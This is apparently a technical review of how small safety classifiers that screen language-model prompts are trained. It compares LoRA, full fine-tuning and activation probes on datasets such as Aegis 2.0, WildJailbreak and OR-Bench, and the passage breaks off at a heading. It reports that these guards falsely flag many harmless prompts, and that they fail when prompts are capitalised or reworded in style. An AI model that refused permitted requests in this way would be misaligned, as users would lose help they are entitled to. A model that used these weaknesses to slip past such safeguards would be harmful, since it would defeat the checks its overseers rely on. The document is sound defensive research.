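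The task was to label a single user prompt as safe or unsafe. Training used 29,095 rows of Aegis 2.0, all with human labels on the prompt. The rows contain 23,076 distinct prompts, of which 165 appear with both labels. Testing used 1,709 Aegis prompts that were not in the training data.

The encoder used a classification head. The decoder had three versions, which used a classification head, generated the word "safe" or "unsafe", or generated that word followed by a one-sentence reason. The team trained every version both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA trained 8,114,176 parameters, in rank 16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, and full fine-tuning trained all 396 million. Each run made one pass through the data, in 1,818 steps of 16 rows. The team used 15 random seeds for each version and training method, or 9 for the versions with a reason.

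Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two methods are equal. The team therefore decided beforehand to call them equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 2 percentage points of zero. Balanced accuracy on the Aegis test prompts was as follows:

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Difference (full minus LoRA) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
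| Encoder, classification head | 82.6% | 84.6% | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% | +2.75 | 1.87 to 3.64 |
| Decoder, verdict only | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.65 | 1.59 to 3.70 |
| Decoder, verdict then reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 | −1.25 to 1.08 |
| Encoder, both learning rates tuned | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 |

In the first three rows, full fine-tuning leads by 2 to 3 points, but each interval crosses the 2-point margin, so the equivalence test was inconclusive. The choice of model mattered more, as the encoder beat the decoder by 3.9 points when both used full fine-tuning and a classification head.

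### The learning rate explains the gap on the encoder

The first four rows of the table use learning rates taken from earlier research, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. The team then tried six rates for each method on the encoder, with five seeds per rate, and measured balanced accuracy on 1,099 validation prompts:

| Multiple of the standard rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
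| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

Both methods did best at a quarter of the standard learning rate. At the standard rate, LoRA scored more than 3 points lower and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points lower. When the team repeated the main test at the best rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the whole interval for the difference lay within the margin.

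The scaling factor may be one reason the standard rate was too high for LoRA. Alderete and colleagues set s to α/√r, with α = 64 and r = 16, which gives 16. Under the original LoRA convention, α/r, it would have been 4. With a larger factor, the same change in A or B has a larger effect on the layer's output.

The standard learning rate also made LoRA unpredictable. At that rate, its 15 encoder runs scored between 77.7% and 84.6%, while the fully fine-tuned runs all scored between 83.9% and 85.2%. A team that trained LoRA once with an unlucky seed could easily have concluded that it needed more data. Tuning the rate reduced the standard deviation across LoRA's runs from 2.0 points to 0.65.

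The tuned result's label count should include the 1,099 validation prompts, which bring it to 30,194 labelled rows. Using those prompts to tune the learning rate raised LoRA's test score by 1.9 points, nearly as much as the 2.1 points it gained at the standard rate when about 17,000 training rows were added (from 12,000 to 29,095). However, the search also took 60 training runs. The team did not run the same search on the decoder, but halving LoRA's rate there raised the verdict-only version's score by 1.7 points, so part of the decoder's gap probably also comes from the learning rate.

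### Training the model to give a reason

The team had expected LoRA to fall further behind when the decoder had to write a reason, because a small correction would have to produce a whole sentence. Instead, LoRA gained 4.0 points and drew level with full fine-tuning, which gained a statistically uncertain 1.3. The reason follows the verdict, so it can't influence the verdict at test time. Any benefit must come from the effect of the longer answers on the weights during training. (Guards that reason before the verdict work differently, and a later section covers them.)

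Ministral 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter general-purpose model, generated the reasons. For each of the 29,095 rows, it was given the prompt and the human label and generated one sentence describing the request and why it warranted the label. The method needs no additional human labels, but it depends on a much larger teacher.

To find out which part of the reason helped, the researchers retrained the LoRA decoder with three kinds of substitute for each prompt's reason: the same sentence after every verdict, a real reason from any other row, and a real reason from another row with the same label.

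| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | – | 66.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 78.2% | None | 58.1% |
| Reason from any row | 80.3% | 42% | 44.3% |
| Reason from a row with the same label | 81.1% | 60% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence shows that length alone does not help. About 40% of the gain depended on the reason matching its own prompt. Reasons from random rows still kept some of the gain, which is harder to explain because many of them contradict the verdict before them. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then had almost nothing more to learn from it. It could never predict the misplaced reasons, so they kept producing a loss throughout training. Alderete and colleagues suggest that LoRA may depend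 more than full fine-tuning on this continuing signal, but they have not tested the idea on both methods.

The 4.0-point gain is probably an overestimate, because both versions were trained at the standard rate, which was too high for the verdict-only one. The gain over the verdict-only version trained at half that rate is 2.3 points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 3.5. The team did not retrain the version with reasons at a lower rate, which might have improved it too.

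### From 4,000 to 29,095 rows

The study's learning curve shows balanced accuracy on the Aegis test prompts at four points during training, all at the standard learning rates:

| | 4,000 rows | 8,000 | 12,000 | 29,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 79.6% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 82.6% |
| Encoder, head, full | 81.1% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 73.0% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 78.0% |
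| Decoder, head, full | 73.7% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 75.6% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 76.6% | 76.9% | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 77.8% | 80.3% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 77.4% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

All eight versions scored highest at the end, so the curves had not levelled off. The fully fine-tuned encoder gained 3.5 points when trained on about six times as many distinct prompts. It scored slightly higher after 4,000 rows than the fully fine-tuned decoder with a head did after 29,095. For a team with few labels, choosing an encoder could therefore matter more than adding several thousand examples.

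The LoRA decoder trained with reasons scored 80.3% after 8,000 rows, higher than the verdict-only version after 29,095. But halving the learning rate raised the verdict-only version to 80.4% on the full data, so the original gap was due at least partly to the learning rate rather than the labels.

All four scores in each row of the table come from the same training runs, so the number of training steps rises with the number of examples, from 250 steps at 4,000 examples to 1,818 at the end. In pilot runs, the models needed about 750 steps to converge, so the scores at 4,000 and 8,000 examples partly reflect unfinished training. A team with only 4,000 labelled examples would train on them several times, and its model might do better than the table suggests. In Alderete and colleagues' pilots, one result from a short, separate training run differed by 5.5 points from the equivalent checkpoint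 of a longer run.

LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on the encoder by 1.4 to 2.3 points in all four comparisons. Any advantage it may have with less data did not appear at 4,000 rows with these learning rates.

### Unfamiliar prompts

The team compared its trained classifiers with the 8B Ministral model that wrote the reasons. Ministral had no training on Aegis 2.0 and received only an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The first three columns show balanced accuracy, and the last two show the share of prompts flagged.

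| | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless | OR-Bench, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 78.4% |
| Decoder, head, full | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% | 72.4% |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 81.8% |
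| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% | 88.4% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Untrained 8B model | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% | 94.7% |

On Aegis 2.0, every trained classifier beat the 8B model. On WildJailbreak, they all scored 8 to 23 points below it, and the weakest was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. They flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3% across its answer formats and still caught more of the toxic prompts. On ToxicChat, the results were mixed, but both decoders trained with reasons beat the 8B model.

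The over-refusal rates are uncertain. Their standard deviation across seeds was 9 to 20 points, although the same runs differed by only 0.4 to 2 points on Aegis 2.0. Two classifiers that perform similarly on familiar prompts can therefore behave very differently on harmless prompts that look suspicious. Putting the Aegis test prompts in capitals lowered the trained classifiers' scores by 8 to 23 points.

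An operator might hope to reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold. Whether this works depends on how well the model ranks prompts. A threshold cuts the ranking at one place, and if many harmless prompts score higher than harmful ones, any cut that catches the harmful prompts will also catch the harmless ones. ROC-AUC measures the ranking itself. These are the values for the classifiers with a head:

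| | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 0.915 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.869 |
| Encoder, full | 0.927 | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
| Decoder, LoRA | 0.871 | 0.560 | 0.835 | 0.653 |
| Decoder, full | 0.896 | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.664 |
| Untrained 8B model | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.994 |

The small classifiers ranked prompts less accurately than the 8B model on all three unfamiliar collections, so changing the threshold can't close the gap. Alderete and colleagues checked this by setting each classifier's threshold to match the 8B model's recall. The best classifier, the fully fine-tuned encoder, then flagged 30% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, against 2.65% for the 8B model, and 20% in WildJailbreak, against 4.85%. On ToxicChat the two were close, and which did better depended on how the team counted the 8B model's answers that gave neither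 label.

The comparison doesn't show that training on Aegis 2.0 made the small models worse. Before training, they scored close to 50% on WildJailbreak. The 8B model is about 20 times larger, comes from a different family and may have been trained on the test collections. The training data could explain some of the over-refusal, since 59% of its rows are unsafe. All these results use the standard learning rates, so the table does not show how the tuned LoRA encoder performs on unfamiliar prompts.

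### Earlier guards trained with LoRA

Developers had used LoRA for guards before anyone compared it carefully with full fine-tuning. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) trained the first Aegis guards on 11,000 human-labelled samples. One of them was Llama Guard with rank 16 adapters and a new list of harm categories. Its F1 on the Aegis test set rose from 0.62 to 0.85, with ambiguous items counted as unsafe.

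The area under the precision-recall curve, which also measures ranking without a threshold, rose only from 0.930 to 0.941. The original Llama Guard already ranked the texts nearly as well as the retrained one, so most of the gain in F1 probably came from a change in the threshold between safe and unsafe. Choosing a new threshold with a few hundred labels might have achieved much of that gain, though Ghosh and colleagues did not test this. The small classifiers on OR-Bench, by contrast, ranked texts poorly, which no threshold could fix. A developer can use a modest labelled test set to find out which problem a model has before paying for more training data.

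*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that shares its weights with the chatbot it protects. The model scores a text for harm when a LoRA adapter and a separate classification head are on, and writes replies as before when the adapter is off. The guard adds between 3 and 10 million parameters to the chatbot, while a separate guard adds one to eight billion. This saves memory, but each check still needs its own pass through the chatbot's layers.

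LoRA-Guard did much less to reduce the need for labels. It was trained on 24,672 prompt-response pairs labelled by crowdworkers, and another 2,514 were used to choose the best of 30 saved versions. Its in-domain F1 was between 0.86 and 0.88. A version of Llama Guard 2 fully fine-tuned on the same dataset reached 0.85, but it had a different base model and data split. On ToxicChat, LoRA-Guard's F1 was between 0.36 and 0.46. On the OpenAI Moderation set, it caught 51% to 56% of the harmful texts, compared with about 80% for the Llama Guard 3 models.

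### Adapters that do nothing

A configuration mistake can leave the adapters or the classification head untrained without stopping the run. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, describe three such mistakes from their work on jailbreak detectors.

In the first case, the developer gave the software the wrong names for the matrices to adapt, so it added no adapters and trained only the classification head. These names differ between models. For instance, "q_proj" in Llama corresponds to "query_proj" in DeBERTa-v3, a widely used encoder. In the second case, a missing task setting left the head at its random starting values. In the third, DeBERTa-v3's calculations overflowed in one 16-bit number format, and the model gave the same output for every text. The same model reached an F1 of 0.963 in another 16-bit format.

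Alderete and colleagues report that the adapter library raises an error if none of the names match, but not if only some do. Majhi and colleagues report that it raises no error even when none match. Different versions of the library might explain the disagreement. The Fiddler team made a mistake of this kind despite having built checks against it. In the decoder with a classification head, most of the head stayed at its starting values under LoRA, and the team had to repeat all 15 runs.

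These errors are especially misleading when labels are scarce, because developers already expect a low score from a small training set. To check for them, a developer can sum r(d + k) over all the matrices that should have adapters and compare the total with the number of trainable adapter parameters the software reports before training starts.

### Does LoRA save labels?

LoRA certainly saves memory, because it trains fewer parameters, but memory is rarely the main expense for a 400-million-parameter guard. Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on rented GPUs for their whole project, including the follow-up experiments. Paying people to read each of 29,095 rows three times would cost far more.

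The best evidence that LoRA can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed comes from general language tasks. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2022) compared several methods with full fine-tuning on seven tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising paraphrases. The training sets had 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples. With 500, LoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning. So did inserting small trainable layers and training only the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs. With 5,000 examples, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, and with 50,000 all the parameter-efficient methods did. Prefix tuning, which is related to the soft prompt, did worse at every size.

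If the same pattern holds for guards, the advantage would appear below 4,000 rows, where Alderete and colleagues' curve begins. But the "500-example" result actually used 1,500 labels per task, because each task also had a development set of 1,000 labelled examples.

*Parameter-Efficient Language Model Tuning with Active Learning in Low-Resource Settings* (2023) also found that parameter-efficient methods beat full fine-tuning when labels were scarce, and that active learning improved the results further. The paper suggests that parameter-efficient methods may have done better because the model kept more of what it learned in pretraining. After parameter-efficient training, its early and middle layers still represented text much as they had before. As with soft prompts, the small number of trainable parameters explains the advantage less well.

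No published study appears to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning for guards on the same few dozen or few hundred harmful requests. Google's Gemma demonstration covers 200 to 800 labels, but it uses only LoRA and its task is hate speech. A fair test would need many seeds and a separate learning-rate search for each method. Without separate searches, an unsuitable learning rate could look like a weakness of LoRA, as it did in the first result on the Ettin encoder.

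When labels are very scarce, the output format may matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A classification head starts from random weights, whereas a generated verdict uses words the model learned in pretraining. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which generating the verdict did better with few examples but lost its advantage as the data grew. Their own learning curve fits this. At 4,000 rows, the decoder that generated its verdict led the one with a head by 2.6 points under LoRA and 2.9 under full fine-tuning. At 29,095 rows, both leads were below one point.

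## Small classifiers on the activations of a frozen model

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. Unlike LoRA and soft prompts, it doesn't change what the model computes. An operator who already runs the model as a chatbot can add a probe with almost no extra computation. A probe can need thousands of labels when harmful and harmless texts share most of their words. Much of the evidence behind probes' reputation for needing very few labels comes from datasets in which the wording reveals the label.

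### How a linear probe is trained

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces an activation vector for every token. The vector has 896 numbers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The developer picks a layer and a token, often the last token of the request because the model has read everything else by then. She runs each labelled text through the frozen model once and saves h, the vector at that position. A linear probe turns h into a score between 0 and 1:

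p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a single offset. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over n labelled texts, y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and the penalty λ‖w‖² keeps the weights small. Nothing else changes, so training never has to send gradients back through the language model. A probe on the 896-number vector has only 897 trainable parameters.

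As with soft prompts, few labels might be enough if the frozen model already separates harmful from harmless requests, because the probe then only has to place a flat boundary between two regions of the activation space. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that in chat models with safety training, harmless, harmful and adversarial prompts formed clusters that a linear classifier could separate.

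However, a boundary that separates the labelled texts proves little when the vector h has more numbers than the dataset has texts. Suppose there are 100 labelled texts and h has 4,096 numbers. If we choose a score t for the probe to give each text before the sigmoid, we get 100 equations, w·h + b = t, with 4,097 unknowns. Unless the vectors are unusually redundant, these equations have infinitely many solutions for any choice of scores, so a probe could fit even random labels without error. For this reason, Saglam and colleagues excluded two subjects with fewer than 4,000 texts each from an experiment on scientific abstracts.

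The penalty on the weights reduces this overfitting by favouring directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps if one of those directions corresponds to harm. But the penalty doesn't stop the classifier from relying on other differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as length or writing style.

### Learning curves from 5 labels to a million

*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) tests the lowest label counts. It trains linear classifiers on the activations of individual layers of several small models, using between 5 and 3,000 labelled texts. On the middle layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B, F1 averaged over both classes was 0.82 with 5 labels, 0.87 with 15, and 0.95 at its peak. Without any training on this data, GPT-4o scored 0.82 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71. The classifier needs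 only the first 12 of the model's 24 layers, so a developer could discard the rest and run a standalone guard of about 320 million parameters.

The unsafe texts came from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful questions, and the safe ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real conversations with chatbots. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising which collection a text came from. The team also tested every layer on the same 1,700 texts and reported the best one, so it used the labels of those texts to choose the layer. With 5 labels, an early layer scored 0.74 and the final layer scored 0.76.

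*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found the same weakness in other public datasets. On several of them, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B ranked texts almost perfectly after 32 labels, but a classifier that only counted words could also predict the labels. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, in which the two texts differ only in the part that decides the label. For harmful requests, Claude rewrote prompts from public collections and gave each a harmless twin. One request asks which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and its twin asks about "stage money" notes. Half of the pairs differ by seven words or fewer.

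Other datasets contain these requests hidden in jailbreaks or in documents that an AI agent reads. The rest test for violations of a given policy clause, for false statements, or for agreement with false statements. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models, using 32 to 1,000,000 labels and three random seeds per setting. They tested the probes on 36,000 further examples from each dataset.

They compared two designs. One is a linear probe on the last token at a single layer. The other reads all layers, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score. They measured error as 1 − ROC-AUC, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the all-layer probe on true and false statements, the errors on the Qwen2.5 models roughly follow

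E = F + (0.5 − F) × B/(B + D√N), with F = 0.15 × N^−0.22 and B = 3,400.

N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. F is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The fraction B/(B + D√N) is the share of the distance from chance to the floor still left to cover. It is 1 with no labels and one half when D = B/√N. The formula gives these values of ROC-AUC:

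| Labels | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.6 billion | 73 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst. Wu and Wei tested seven sizes of the same model family. When they fitted each size separately, the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its error floor and the largest needed 240. Mozes and colleagues had suggested a similar pattern for soft prompts, but they used only two models and trained them for unequal numbers of steps.

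These numbers should not be used to estimate how many labels a classifier of harmful requests needs. The same form of curve fitted all six tasks, but B has to be measured for each one. B also varies between model families. It was only 400 for Qwen3.5 on true and false statements, so a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model would get halfway after about 130 labels.

The last-token probe gets close to its floor with fewer labels than the all-layer probe, probably in part because it has far fewer weights (3,584 against 100,352 on Qwen2.5 7B). On the 32-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe was better up to about 9,100 labels, where the all-layer probe overtook it. The last-token probe is therefore the better starting point for a team with a few hundred labels.

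Few of the million labels in each set required new human work. A database of facts supplied the labels for the true and false statements, and the label in the harmful-request pairs depends on which twin Claude was writing. The test examples were built the same way as the training examples, so the curves show in-domain performance. The curves also come mainly from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. On the true and false statements, probes on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had lower errors than probes on the base models at every size.

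### Anthropic's probes and their training data

The best-known probes in practical use did not rely on small datasets. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Anthropic had been using separate language models as classifiers, which added about a quarter to the cost of running the chatbot. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* compares such classifiers with probes on the chatbot's own activations, and with a copy of the chatbot with only its final layers retrained.

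A long prompt may contain only a few dangerous words, so the team tried three ways of turning many tokens into one score. The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens. The moving-average probe scores each token separately, smooths the scores with

m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1),

and takes the highest value of m. The suffix probe adds a question about harmful biological content to the end of the prompt and reads the activation there.

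| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the chatbot's | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Final layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to a classifier costing 25% |

The compute figures for the mean and moving-average probes and for the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

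The team trained all the methods on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Claude models wrote every prompt from a list of permitted and forbidden content, and the team then added jailbreak templates, other languages and ciphers. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from people who had attacked an earlier system. Nobody had yet tried to defeat the new probes directly, and the team warns that the probes might be easier to fool because they are inside the model under attack.

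The partly retrained models had a clearly higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts. The researchers think the larger underlying model generalised better to unfamiliar attacks. A developer who compared the methods only by their loss on a small validation set could have discarded the better one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the all-layer probe that Wu and Wei later studied. The probe monitors the chatbot's reply as well as the request, and can stop the reply partway through. This makes the labels harder to use, because the probe has to score every token while each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with the same innocent sentences as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on those sentences.

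The team changed the loss to avoid this. Let z_t be the probe's score before the sigmoid, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. The loss for an exchange with label y is

L = Σ a_t × CE(y, σ(z_t)), where a_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j),

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the sum in a_t runs over all scored positions. Positions with low scores get little weight, so the probe receives only a small penalty for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. Averaging and weighting each improved detection, and combining them worked best.

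The team used probabilities from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 as labels, but the yes-or-no labels from its synthetic data pipeline worked about as well. The probe trained on roughly 25% of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve it. The team gives this amount only as a share, so other developers can't tell from it how many examples are enough.

The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. It nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic uses it as a first filter, so a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

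### A larger probe on Llama 3.1 8B

Some probes are small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer network on the last token's activations in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They give its size as 12.6 million parameters, though the layer sizes they list add up to 13.9 million. They trained and tested it separately on three datasets:

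| Dataset | Labelled examples, including test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, direct prompts only | about 100,000 | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | about 364,000 | 82.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | about 26,000 | 83.5% |

BeaverTails contains questions and answers labelled for 14 kinds of harm. Khatri and colleagues left out WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, so the probe's near-perfect score on that dataset does not show that it can detect jailbreaks. On Aegis 2.0, the probe scored slightly higher than WildGuard (81.9%), but the probe had been trained on Aegis 2.0, while WildGuard had been trained on a different dataset. They report no test of the probe on data from a source it had not seen in training.

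The paper concludes that a flat boundary can separate harmful from harmless activations. Its results don't establish this, since the probe can learn curved boundaries and the team reports no linear probe for comparison. The results also don't show how well the probe works with few labels. The probe takes little extra compute only for an operator who already runs Llama 3.1 8B.

### Do probes detect harm or wording?

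High scores like these might come from recognising the style of harmful prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate a collection of harmful questions from a collection of ordinary requests. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources was above 98%. But a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

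The probes missed most harmful prompts in datasets they weren't trained on, catching 0% to 31% of those in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

The team then asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes on three of the models still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o rephrased some of them without changing their meaning, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. Apparently, the style of a request had been enough for the probes to flag it. On XSTest's safe prompts, the false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

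This is strong evidence against probes trained in this way, but it doesn't show that activations contain only surface information. The harmless training prompts came from collections such as Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, so harm and the typical phrasing of a harmful question nearly always appeared together. A probe could therefore fit the training data without separating the two. Wang and colleagues also don't compare the probes with a fully fine-tuned guard trained on the same prompts, and such a guard might have learned the same shortcut.

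Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest's 450 prompts. Alarming words appear in both the safe and unsafe prompts, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on those words. For the tests on XSTest, he held out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart, and chose the layer using only the remaining prompts. The probes therefore used only the 450 labels, of which 200 were unsafe. For comparison, he trained a text-only classifier on short sequences of characters. He then tested the probes and this classifier on OR-Bench without further training.

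| | ROC-AUC, XSTest | ROC-AUC, OR-Bench | Hard harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes clearly detected something that the text-only classifier missed. On OR-Bench, their advantage over that classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama it was within the margin of error. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so their false alarms were mostly on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The estimated share of mislabelled prompts in OR-Bench is far too small to explain false-alarm rates of 29% to 42%.

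The thresholds did not transfer either. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, because the probes gave those prompts lower scores. This may also explain part of the collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found, since they measured it at a fixed threshold. A new threshold would help with the lower scores, but not with a poor ranking such as Llama's 0.669.

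Changing the model affected the probes' performance less than changing the prompts did. Tsatsos applied each probe, unaltered, to two later models developed from the same base: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. ROC-AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. But false alarms could still rise. On the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the hard harmless prompts. Reusing a probe saves the work of fitting a new one, but it saves little labelling if the probe judges only requests, because a developer can run the same labelled requests through the new model and train again.

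## A few hundred expert labels for ad-safety models

Soft prompts, LoRA and probes all start from a given set of labelled examples. A team at Google Ads worked on the earlier step of choosing which examples people should label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports that a few hundred expert labels trained the larger of two small models better than about 100,000 crowdsourced labels did. The experiments reduced the number of labels a few hundredfold. The 10,000x in the title refers to production systems, for which the paper gives no results.

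### How the loop picks examples

The aim is to find ads that break a policy, for example clickbait. Each round has six steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the policy and labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign. In the first round it has had no training on the task and misses much of the clickbait.
2. An algorithm sorts the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads. It clusters the ads labelled benign separately.
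3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the algorithm looks for pairs of ads that are close neighbours but have different labels.
4. If there are more pairs than the experts have time for, pairs that cover a larger part of the pool go first.
5. Experts label the ads in these pairs. A random split sends some of the labelled ads to evaluation and the rest to training.
6. The model trains on its share, and the next round begins.

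The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

When two nearly identical ads get opposite labels, either the model has made a mistake or a small difference between the ads decides the case. An expert's answer is useful both times. Drawing pairs from many clusters also keeps the experts from reading a hundred versions of one ad. (*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) applies a related idea to guards that reason before their verdict, by picking out training prompts that a guard gets right only some of the time.)

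Like other forms of active learning, the loop can miss some of the model's mistakes. If the model labels a harmful ad benign and has labelled nothing similar as clickbait, no expert sees the ad.

### Cohen's kappa

Policy experts disagree about ads, so Krause and Chang did not treat any label as the correct answer. They measured how well two raters agree, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

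Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labelled items at random while keeping their own overall rate of "clickbait" labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two experts label 100 ads. Both call 30 of them clickbait and 50 benign, and each calls 10 ads clickbait that the other calls benign. They agree on 80 ads, so p_o = 0.80. Each used the clickbait label 40 times, so p_e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and

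κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which makes plain accuracy useless for rare harms. If an expert marks 5 ads in 100 as clickbait and a model marks none, they agree on 95%, but chance agreement (p_e) is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. However, kappa also depends on how common clickbait is among the ads. When two raters agree on 95% of ads, kappa is 0.90 if each marks 40% as clickbait, but only 0.47 if each marks 5%.

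### The experiment

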